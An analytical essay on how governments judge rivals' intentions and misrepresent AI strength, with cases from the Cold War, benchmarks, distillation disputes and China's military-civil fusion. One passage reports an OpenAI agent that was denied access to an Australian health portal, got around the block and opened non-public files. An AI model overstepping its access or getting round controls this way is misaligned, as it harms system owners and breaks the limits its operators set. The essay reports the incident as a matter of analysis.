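Yoder also argues that an observer who has identified an act as unfriendly may still not know which goal it serves. China's push for control of the South China Sea might be about natural resources, national identity, regional military power or command of shipping routes. Only the last two matter much to the United States. He compares this to an equation with two unknowns, because the observer knows neither what the other state wants nor how much it cares about each issue. In the late nineteenth century,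 the United States quarrelled with Britain over several matters in the Western Hemisphere. Once it had got its way, the two countries' wider aims turned out to be largely compatible, so a British analyst who had expected the same conflict worldwide would have been badly wrong.

### Acts that nobody ordered

All of this assumes that a state's behaviour, however ambiguous, results from someone's decision. That assumption is weaker for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks.

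In June 2026, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that one agent requested information from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. When the portal denied it access, the agent found a way around the restriction and opened non-public files. It also visited three other government websites, where it looked only at public information.

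OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Services Australia later referred the matter to the cybersecurity centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. By then about three months had passed since the intrusion, and the government's own systems had not detected it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) later drew on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

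The government saw the incident as a company's failure. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the access unauthorised but stressed that the portal held aggregated statistics rather than patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and was especially annoyed that the notice came late. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that "our models took actions we did not intend". The outlet also described the breach as one of several recent ones by AI agents, and said it could be the first known case of an agent hacking a government website.

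Australia could judge its case easily because the company was from an allied country and had admitted the intrusion, and medical spending statistics would probably have been of little interest to a spy. A rival's defence ministry that discovered such an intrusion in its own network would have a harder time. If it had found the traces in June and demanded an explanation in July, nobody could have given it a true one, because OpenAI itself didn't yet know what had happened. Washington could have sincerely denied involvement and still not been believed.

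Bayes' rule shows how much such accidents weaken an intrusion as evidence of hostility. Suppose a hostile state has a 40 per cent chance of breaking into a certain network in a given year, and an innocent state's systems have a 2 per cent chance. An observer who thinks a state is 30 per cent likely to be hostile, and then discovers that it has broken in, should raise her estimate to about 90 per cent. If agents that stray into networks by accident raise the innocent state's chance to 10 per cent, the same discovery should raise her estimate only to about 63 per cent. A hostile state's agents will presumably stray too, but allowing for this raises the answer only to about 66 per cent.

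At 63 per cent, an innocent government is still under more suspicion than before the intrusion, and a guilty one has a plausible excuse. An observer who keeps using the old figure of 2 per cent as accidents become common will be far too confident. To correct the figure, she needs to know how often agents stray, which AI companies are usually the first to learn. A company that waits weeks to report an intrusion therefore also makes it harder for governments to judge the next one.

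### How governments have read intentions

While Bayes' rule sets out how an observer should reason, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines what evidence governments have actually used to judge an adversary's long-term aims. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her cases were British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

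She tested three explanations. According to the capabilities thesis, observers infer aims from the size and growth of the adversary's forces. According to the behaviour thesis, they look at costly acts such as an invasion, a withdrawal or an arms treaty. Her own explanation, selective attention, is that leaders rely on their expectations and vivid personal impressions, while intelligence services rely on whatever they are best at measuring.

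The Soviet arsenal grew throughout Carter's presidency, but Yarhi-Milo found that neither he nor his two main foreign policy advisers based their view of Soviet aims on it. In February 1978 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, with no mention of military capabilities. Brzezinski came to see Soviet interventions in Africa as part of a grand design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw them as opportunism. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter decided that Moscow was expansionist, partly because he felt personally betrayed by Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, whom he had met six months earlier. Vance did not change his view of Soviet aims and called the invasion an aberration.

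Reagan changed his mind in the other direction. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's domestic reforms impressed him and his secretary of state, George Shultz, but Reagan also cited having come to like and trust Gorbachev over four summits. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, concluded from the same events that the Soviet Union had not given up its aggressive aims. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, also trusted his impressions, and after meeting Hitler in September 1938 he wrote that this was "a man who could be relied upon".

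The intelligence services mostly counted weapons. American analysts linked Soviet aims to the balance of forces and did not revise their estimates until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had changed his view. Five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. In April 1938, Britain's Chiefs of Staff calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, admitted that intelligence was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Yarhi-Milo also noticed that analysts reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then using those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

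Her study doesn't try to settle who was right, though Chamberlain and the Chiefs of Staff plainly were not, and it covers only three cases, all Western democracies judging dictatorships. Still, it gives some idea of how governments might handle a rival's AI industry. Intelligence agencies with the same habits would count chips and megawatts, the evidence for which the ratio in Bayes' rule is closest to one. If they also assumed that the rival was building for war when they forecast its future compute, they would repeat the circular argument about Soviet forces. Leaders would pay more attention to vivid events, such as a summit or a frightening break-in by a foreign AI agent, than to a table of electricity use.

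Yarhi-Milo distinguishes her account from Bayes' rule. The rule allows people to start from different priors, so the disagreement between Brzezinski and Vance is consistent with it. But it also requires contrary evidence to lower a person's confidence at least a little, and some of these officials stayed just as confident. So a state can't count on the other side noticing its gesture, even when the gesture involves real sacrifice.

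### Can anyone know a state's intentions?

Structural realists raise a more radical objection to blaming AI for making states' intentions hard to read, which is that they were never readable. They hold that states compete because no higher authority protects them from one another. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, so competition will remain the norm. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on that article, he applies the argument to China's rise and warns of spirals that could end in arms races or even war.

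Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, examines the cases that seem hardest for his argument, including the friendship between Britain and the United States after 1895 and the end of the Cold War. He maintains that even then the governments were acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security. Reagan agreed in 1988 that the Cold War was over, which is hard to reconcile with this claim, although Rosato could reply that a president may feel sure without good grounds, as Chamberlain did.

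The chapter *Against Optimism* also rejects the argument that many weak clues can add up to a dependable one. Whether they can depends on whether the clues share a cause. Ten data centres add up to little because they do. Five clues with unrelated causes, each twice as likely to come from a hostile state as from a peaceful one, would raise an observer's estimate of the probability that the state is hostile from 30 per cent to about 93 per cent. These might be a leaked contract, a defector's account, an unusual exercise, a purchase of hardened chips and a new classified network. The difficulty is finding five that are unrelated and that the other state has not planted.

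In *Correspondence* (2015), Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in the journal that had published his article. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are the best-known defenders of the view that states can learn about each other's motives from costly behaviour. Yoder and Haynes (2020) summarise this optimistic view as the claim that peaceful states should always be able to find a gesture costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. In a passage that Yarhi-Milo quotes, Glaser argues that a military build-up can convince an adversary that a state wants to expand for reasons other than its own security. A state can therefore improve its reputation by arming less than a greedy state would. Kydd suggests that two states could build trust gradually, beginning with a trade treaty and, once reassured, going on to a security treaty.

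Yoder notes that both men accept limits, acknowledging that a peaceful state gives up a lot by sticking to defensive weapons when offensive ones are more efficient. He also objects to Kydd's example because a state may be cooperative about trade and hostile about security, so the first treaty is weaker evidence about the second than Kydd supposes.

Much of the disagreement is about how much certainty a government needs. Rosato is right that no state can be sure of another's intentions, but governments seldom need to be sure. If a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth taking only if the chance of that loss is above 10 per cent. Evidence that lowered the estimate from 30 per cent to 5 per cent would change the decision, even though the government would still not be certain. Glaser and Kydd need only show that such evidence sometimes exists, and the history of missile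 silos suggests that it does.

Glaser's and Kydd's replies, however, don't help much with civilian AI. Glaser's build-up is informative because tanks have no commercial use, but data centres have plenty. Kydd's small first step must be one that a hostile state would hesitate to take, but a hostile state would gladly sign a treaty on trade in commercial AI. The pessimists are therefore roughly right about data centres, though the reason has more to do with the technology than with the nature of intentions. Glaser and Kydd have the stronger argument about AI that is closer to use in weapons, where civilian benefits are small, whenever outsiders can observe it.

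Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, debate an article that treats China's public statements as evidence that its intentions are steady. One criticism is that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, it acts faster and accepts more risk as its capabilities grow. If so, a government could read China's goals accurately and still be surprised by what China does once it is stronger.

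## How states can misrepresent their AI strength and purposes

A state may have good reason to hide its growing strength, or to boast of strength it does not yet have. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) used such reasons to explain why governments fight instead of settling. War destroys lives and money, so two governments that agreed on its likely outcome should both prefer to divide the gains in the same way without fighting.

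His example is a dispute over $100 in which war would cost each side $20. If both sides expect an even chance of winning, each values war at $50 − $20 = $30, and any division that gives each at least $30 is better for both. If each is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. Let p be one side's estimate of its own chance of winning and r the other side's estimate of its own. A peaceful deal exists only if

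(100p − 20) + (100r − 20) ≤ 100, which means p + r ≤ 1.4

Rivals can be a little overconfident and still avoid war. But if each believed that its secret AI systems gave it a 75 per cent chance of winning, their estimates would add up to 150 per cent and no deal would satisfy both.

Fearon argues that fully rational governments would disagree like this only if each knew something the other didn't. They could in principle share this information. In 1914, for example, German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. But a government wants a favorable deal as well as peace, so it has a reason to answer falsely. Fearon shows in a simple model that cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for lying, changes neither the rival's demands nor the risk of war.

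Fearon also lists reasons to hide strength. A state may fear that revealing a capability would make it vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack, and it may conceal its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends his argument to a race for superhuman AI. It gives more weight to the other cause of war he identified, states' inability to bind themselves to keep an agreement.

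### Why it is harder to look harmless than to look strong

In Fearon's account, states mostly want to look strong. In an April 2026 article, Yoder points out that a state seeking trust has the opposite incentive, and he argues that winning trust is usually harder than looking strong.

In his account, a conflict of aims depends on how much a state wants from others and how badly it wants it. A state bargaining over one island may exaggerate both by demanding a second island it hardly cares about and threatening to fight for the two. A state seeking trust instead plays down how much it wants and how badly it wants it.

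A state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival is unsure of the state's aims and can hurt it by taking precautions. If the rival could do nothing, the state would gain more from a fierce reputation. In the models Yoder reviews, very hostile states don't bother with reassurance either, because they would rather pursue their aims at once than wait. In AI, an obvious precaution is to withhold chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of advanced US computing power in data centres abroad. A government whose companies depend on US chips has a strong reason to seem peaceful.

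One of the three barriers to reassurance that Yoder identifies is a shift in power, which makes a rising state's good behaviour a poor guide to its later conduct. His example is China in the early 2000s. But growth makes a rising state's threats more credible. If it didn't care much about a dispute, it would back down and wait, so a rising state that threatens war now probably means it. Yoder thinks China has moved from reassurance to threats. Beijing used to play down the urgency of its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, under the motto "hide capabilities and bide time". It now advertises its willingness to fight for them, under the motto "striving for achievement".

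Another barrier is that a state often has to give something up to offer sincere reassurance. A leader can make a threat believable by promising in public to carry it out, because voters will think her weak if she backs down. A determined leader loses nothing by this, since she intends to keep her word. Promises of restraint work less well, because voters tend to punish concessions more than toughness. Yoder cites experiments in which people punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Other gestures, such as cutting the army, leave even a peaceful state weaker against third countries. A state that buys weapons to look tough, by contrast, can use them if war comes. Likewise, a state that builds data centres to impress a rival still has the computing power afterwards.

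The remaining barrier is uncertainty about which goal an unfriendly act serves. In bargaining, a state does best to be honest about its priorities. Yoder gives the example of the United States, which in the 1960s admitted that it would give way over Czechoslovakia so that the Soviet Union would believe it would not give way over Berlin. A hostile state seeking trust instead misrepresents its priorities by attributing its actions to a goal the other side cares little about. Nazi Germany presented its expansion in the 1930s as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. A government building up a general-purpose technology has even more innocent explanations to choose from, and several will usually be true.

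Yoder accepts that reassurance may be possible. He also treats the frequency of honest signals that require little sacrifice in each situation as an empirical question, which he approaches mainly through mechanisms other scholars have proposed. The argument about rising power seems the most secure of the three because it assumes only that a hostile government can wait.

### Four kinds of misrepresentation

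These incentives lead to four kinds of false picture.

| Misrepresentation | Who gains | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating strength | A government seeking concessions; a company seeking investors | Independent tests, satellite photographs, a crisis that calls the bluff |
| Hiding strength | A rising state that fears sanctions; an armed force with a secret weapon | Leaks, purchase records, use in war |
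| Presenting military work as civilian | A state that has signed a treaty or needs foreign technology | Defectors, accidents, inspections, contracts |
| Exaggerating a rival's strength or military purpose | Armed services seeking money; companies seeking subsidies or lighter rules; politicians | Better intelligence, outside tests, later events |

A single lie can misrepresent both compute and efficiency. A company that concealed half its chips would make its engineers look twice as efficient as they are.

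A government with a secret weapon must choose whether to reveal it. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* examines this choice in long peacetime rivalries. A hidden capability cannot impress a rival, but revealing it lets the rival look for a way to defeat it. Their earlier *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) makes the same point with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet device that would destroy the world fails to deter an attack because Moscow hasn't yet announced it. Green and Long found that states are more willing to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when the rival may not be able to counter it, whereas most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal one.

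If they are right, governments should boast about their AI in general and keep quiet about particular uses. Suppose a state's model has found a flaw in the software of a rival's air defences. If the state announces the flaw, the rival will repair it. But the state can safely announce that its models are good at finding flaws, because the rival can't repair a flaw it hasn't found, and if the rival does repair this one, the state can use the model to look for another.

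States sometimes reveal a capability in order to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can show just enough to make rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand. An article in War on the Rocks counts the American unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the Cold War successes of this approach. The approach is riskier with an AI model if it involves publishing the weights, because rivals then get the capability itself.

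### The missile gap

Accusing a government of misrepresentation is easier than proving it, because a false statement is a deception only if the speaker knew it was false. Otherwise it may be a mistake or the kind of optimism common in sales pitches. In two Cold War cases, one about strength and the other about purpose, archives and participants' accounts later settled most of the question.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. That December, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could say that when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev replied that the important thing was to make the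 Americans believe it.

Many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates of Soviet missile strength than the other services. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites. The pictures gradually covered the places where Soviet missiles were expected to be, and in September 1961 an American estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. The true figure was probably closer to four. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. The speech also revealed an American strength, because Moscow could infer from it how much the satellites saw.

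The episode contains a proven deception and a less certain case. Khrushchev knew the numbers. The Air Force's analysts had an interest in high estimates, but they also had little evidence, and an analyst who expects the worst can be sincere. (The United States was misrepresenting something too. It flew the Corona satellites under the name Discoverer and told the public that they were for scientific research.)

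Satellite cameras settled the question because a large missile on its launch pad is visible from above and has no civilian use. They would have been much less useful for checking a rival's claims about software.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Two years later it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for pharmaceuticals and microbiology. Biopreparat did produce vaccines and medicines, but behind this work it ran a huge weapons programme on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people.

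Satellites could photograph the institutes and fermentation plants, but a country with a pharmaceutical industry needs those anyway. The strongest outward sign came from another part of the Soviet programme, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that leaked anthrax in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists accepted the explanation.

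Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989. British and American inspectors visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts continued to deny everything. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had continued in violation of the treaty. That year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and supplied much more detail.

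The deception had lasted about fifteen years, far longer than the missile gap, although it involved thousands of people and dozens of buildings. A team that fine-tunes a model for military use might have twenty members and no distinctive building, and it would have fewer potential defectors.

### What counts as AI strength

People could check Khrushchev's claim by counting missiles, but there is no agreed measure of AI strength. A country might lead because it has the best models, the most compute, the most skilled researchers or the widest use of AI in its economy, so it can claim to lead by whichever measure suits it.

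Compute is the easiest part of AI strength to estimate, but analysts have misread it. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier. Days later the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, then credited a small and very talented team with making up for much of the shortage, and noted that Chinese companies can easily rent processors abroad. According to The Business Times, an informed source said that Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. Counting only the chips inside China would miss any compute rented abroad.

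Claims about cost can also mislead. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a figure of $5.576 million for training its V3 model, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of processor time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many commentators took this for the whole cost of building the model and concluded that China could match American companies for almost nothing. The mistake was largely theirs, because DeepSeek had stated plainly in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

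Ding and Dafoe would put more weight on how widely a country uses the technology. They argue that general-purpose technologies strengthen armed forces slowly, through many small applications and a more productive economy. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and it fell behind Britain in electrifying its forces as a whole. Russia kept pace in submarines, which depended much less on a broad industrial base.

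Other scholars expected commercial technology to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning a technology is not the same as using it well, and that an army didn't become electrified by buying one dynamo. Civilian economies also differ in how widely they use a technology. By Ding and Dafoe's calculation, American computer use grew to nearly double the Japanese rate between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers. Their main evidence comes from one technology and one comparison, and AI may spread faster than electricity did. If their account holds for AI, though, a rival can learn rather little about a state's military strength from its best model, and would learn more from how thousands of offices and depots use AI, which no published score measures.

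### Test scores and the gap between the United States and China

AI test scores depend heavily on how the tester runs the test, even though they look more objective than estimates of national strength. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which treats every developer's model alike, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information is available to the model during a long task.

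Both numbers are true, so someone could, without lying, quote 99.9 per cent to argue that the United States had built a machine as capable as a person, or 62.7 per cent to play that down. A reader who saw only one of the numbers would be badly informed.

Safeguards can also make a model's strength hard to measure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 refused some test questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored what a customer would get, including the refusals and substitutions. Anthropic did not publicly release Mythos 5, so independent testers couldn't measure it.

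AISI, the British government's testing body, has estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Jack Clark (2026) reports its findings, which rest on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, in *Import AI 465*. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the matter.) GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell between two American models from August and November 2025. AISI put the general gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer in simulated attacks that required many steps.

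A government could easily misuse this estimate. AISI compared open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. It tested only one field and couldn't include models that companies hadn't released. A good score also doesn't show how many copies of a model a country can afford to run.

The same gap in months also represents a larger difference in ability when AI improves faster. As a rough illustration, if the best models double in some measure of ability every four months, a competitor four months behind has half the leader's ability, and one seven months behind has about 30 per cent. If doubling takes a year, a competitor four months behind has 79 per cent. If progress sped up, an official could therefore report a shrinking gap in months while the difference in ability grew.

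Observers can reach very different conclusions about the same model, as they did with Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that China appeared to be rapidly erasing the American lead, and that developers in blind tests had preferred K3 to every leading US model for designing the visible parts of websites. Alberto, in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, put the gap at zero. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that in coding sessions K3 matched the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which would put it roughly four to six months behind.

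A columnist who had used Moonshot's K3 for a week thought it was far weaker than the top models at finding security flaws, as he wrote in Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*. He compared benchmarks to take-home exams, which are easy to cheat on. Others accused Moonshot of training the model to do well on standard tests.

Moonshot's announcement was more modest than much of the coverage. According to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the company admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The more exaggerated claims came from outsiders. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that many people want to say that Chinese open models are catching up. Some favour open models, and others would like to see OpenAI and Anthropic fail.

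### Did Kimi K3 rely on distillation?

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies legitimately distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that Moonshot had used fake accounts to hold over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic said it had traced the campaign through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, warned that distillation lets foreigners release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns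 to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Six days later, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Kratsios announced that the government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. Washington restricts the sale of these chips to China. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips, disagreed about them.

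The dispute combines several claims that need different evidence. The claim that Moonshot questioned American models under false identities is fairly well supported. Anthropic's account is specific, although it comes from a competitor and outsiders can't inspect the underlying data. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory against six Chinese firms, including Moonshot. The advisory listed which American models each firm had targeted and how the firms disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

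The evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable is weaker. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports researchers' objections that officials had offered no proof. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts also doubted Fable could have been the main source, because the two models launched so close together.

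One clue was that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, researchers tested whether K3 had a hidden Claude-like character that a prompt could bring out. They found none, and suggested that any Claude material in its training had become part of K3's ordinary manner. Such material could have come from distillation or from the web, where people post many conversations with Claude, so the clue doesn't identify Fable as the source or show how much Moonshot used.

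How much of K3's ability came from American models is even less certain. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the results were "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that its gains came from changes to the model's architecture. But in November, anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, and that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If they are right, distillation was a real help to Moonshot, though perhaps far from the whole explanation.

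Even if Moonshot distilled K3 from American models, K3's test scores would still show which problems it can solve. But they could mislead readers about Moonshot's ability to keep up if American companies cut off access. Z.AI's delayed flagship model suggests that dependence on this access may be considerable.

The American agencies went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They were more careful about the state's role. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that they judged the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the activity. That does not mean the government directed it, and Beijing has rejected similar accusations before. There is good reason to think that Moonshot concealed how it used American models, but nobody has shown that the Chinese state used K3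 to misrepresent its strength.

The accusers had motives too. American companies want protection from cheaper competitors, and the White House was preparing for talks with China's president, Xi Jinping. The day before Kratsios's accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, which gave it a strong reason to present K3 as its own achievement.

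### Claims from Xi'an and Washington

In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China said that a system built on DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a conventional planning team would need 48 hours. The claim remains unverified, though Reuters repeated it that October in a report on Chinese military interest in DeepSeek.

The comparison looks strange because ten thousand scenarios in 48 hours is one every 17 seconds, and no team of officers can seriously assess a battle at that rate. The machine's speed is not impressive in itself either, because an ordinary computer can produce thousands of scenarios by changing a few inputs, such as the weather or the size of a unit. The difficult part is judging which plans would work. To check the claim, an outsider would need the scenarios, the researchers' definition of "assess" and a trial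 in which officers used the results.

The researchers may have described a real experiment in the most flattering terms, as people with a new system often do, and none of this shows that they lied. But "10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds" is easy to remember, and the claim can get from a university announcement into a foreign briefing on Chinese military power without anyone having tested it. An analyst who wants to know what the Chinese army uses will learn more from its procurement records.

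American claims about the AI race have often come from people with a stake in the response. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal commission, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had run Google and invested in AI companies. The commission's members were not disinterested judges of how much funding AI deserved, though they published their reasoning at length and may well have been right.

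In a March 2025 submission to the White House on copyright, OpenAI used the same rivalry to support its case. It claimed that the race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost the right to use copyrighted works. OpenAI had an obvious commercial motive for this prediction, and a court or legislature might doubt it even while accepting the legal argument. Because the claim was a forecast, it is more accurate to call it lobbying than deception.

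Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race. At the time, the US government was preventing Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. Within hours, Nvidia published a softer statement from Huang, which described China as "nanoseconds behind" and called on America to win by attracting the world's developers. Huang may have believed both statements, but both also supported the case for selling more chips.

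## What the record shows about military use of commercial AI in China and the United States

Both governments say they want AI in their armed forces. It is much harder to find out which commercial products the forces use, for what purpose, and whether the makers agreed. Tenders, patents, research papers, contracts and court cases give partial answers. To treat the two countries alike, it helps to ask four questions about each: what the government says, what the companies say, what the documents show, and what a foreign observer could fairly conclude.

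### Military-civil fusion

Public documents show that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), PLA leaders think of modernisation in three stages: machinery, then networks and data, and finally "intelligentization", in which AI helps officers decide faster and strike more precisely. Chinese diplomats meanwhile urge restraint, and in a 2021 position paper Beijing asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The two positions are compatible, because an army can want AI without expecting absolute advantage.

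The PLA's traditional suppliers are large state-owned companies, which have struggled to develop AI. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and defence research, industry and procurement, so that the PLA can also draw on ordinary technology companies. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he set up a commission to run it, with himself as chairman. Chinese officials have used the phrase much less in public since about 2020, by which time the US government was citing the policy as a reason for restrictions. They may have changed the policy or only stopped using the name.

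Western observers disagree about how far China's military-civil fusion works in practice. In 2020 the US State Department described it as eliminating the barriers between China's civilian and military sectors. If that is right, any advanced Chinese laboratory is more or less a military supplier. People who take this view often cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 paper for CNAS, the Washington think tank, that American officials often mistook what China hoped to do for what it had done. A government may keep promoting a policy for years because the policy isn't working.

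Contract awards offer a way to test the two views. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the paper looks closely at the 338 that won at least two. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties.

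The old suppliers therefore still lead, which supports Kania and Laskai. But the average winner had fewer than two contracts, and 1,222 organisations had only one, so the army does not buy from a closed circle. Probasco and colleagues accept that the supplier base has become more varied. The study can't show how much the newcomers matter, because CSET did not examine the organisations with a single award, where newcomers may be most common, and because ranking suppliers by number of contracts gives a small order the same weight as a large one.

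The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under a provision called Section 1260H. A company can qualify by contributing to military-civil fusion, for example by having premises in a special enterprise zone, even if it sells nothing to the Chinese army. Its presence on the list is therefore good evidence of how Washington sees it, but much weaker evidence that it has sold the army anything. In December 2025 the heads of nine congressional committees, all Republicans according to Republic World (2025), asked the Pentagon to add more firms, including developers of large AI models. In their letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), they welcomed reports that a senior official wanted to add Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Alibaba has said that it is neither a military company nor part of any fusion strategy.

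### What the Chinese army has asked for

Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Unlike award notices, which name a winner, these requests describe what the buyer wants. They selected the requests from a larger collection using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the original Chinese. Their paper covers command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. They left most requests about robots, vehicles and chips for later work.

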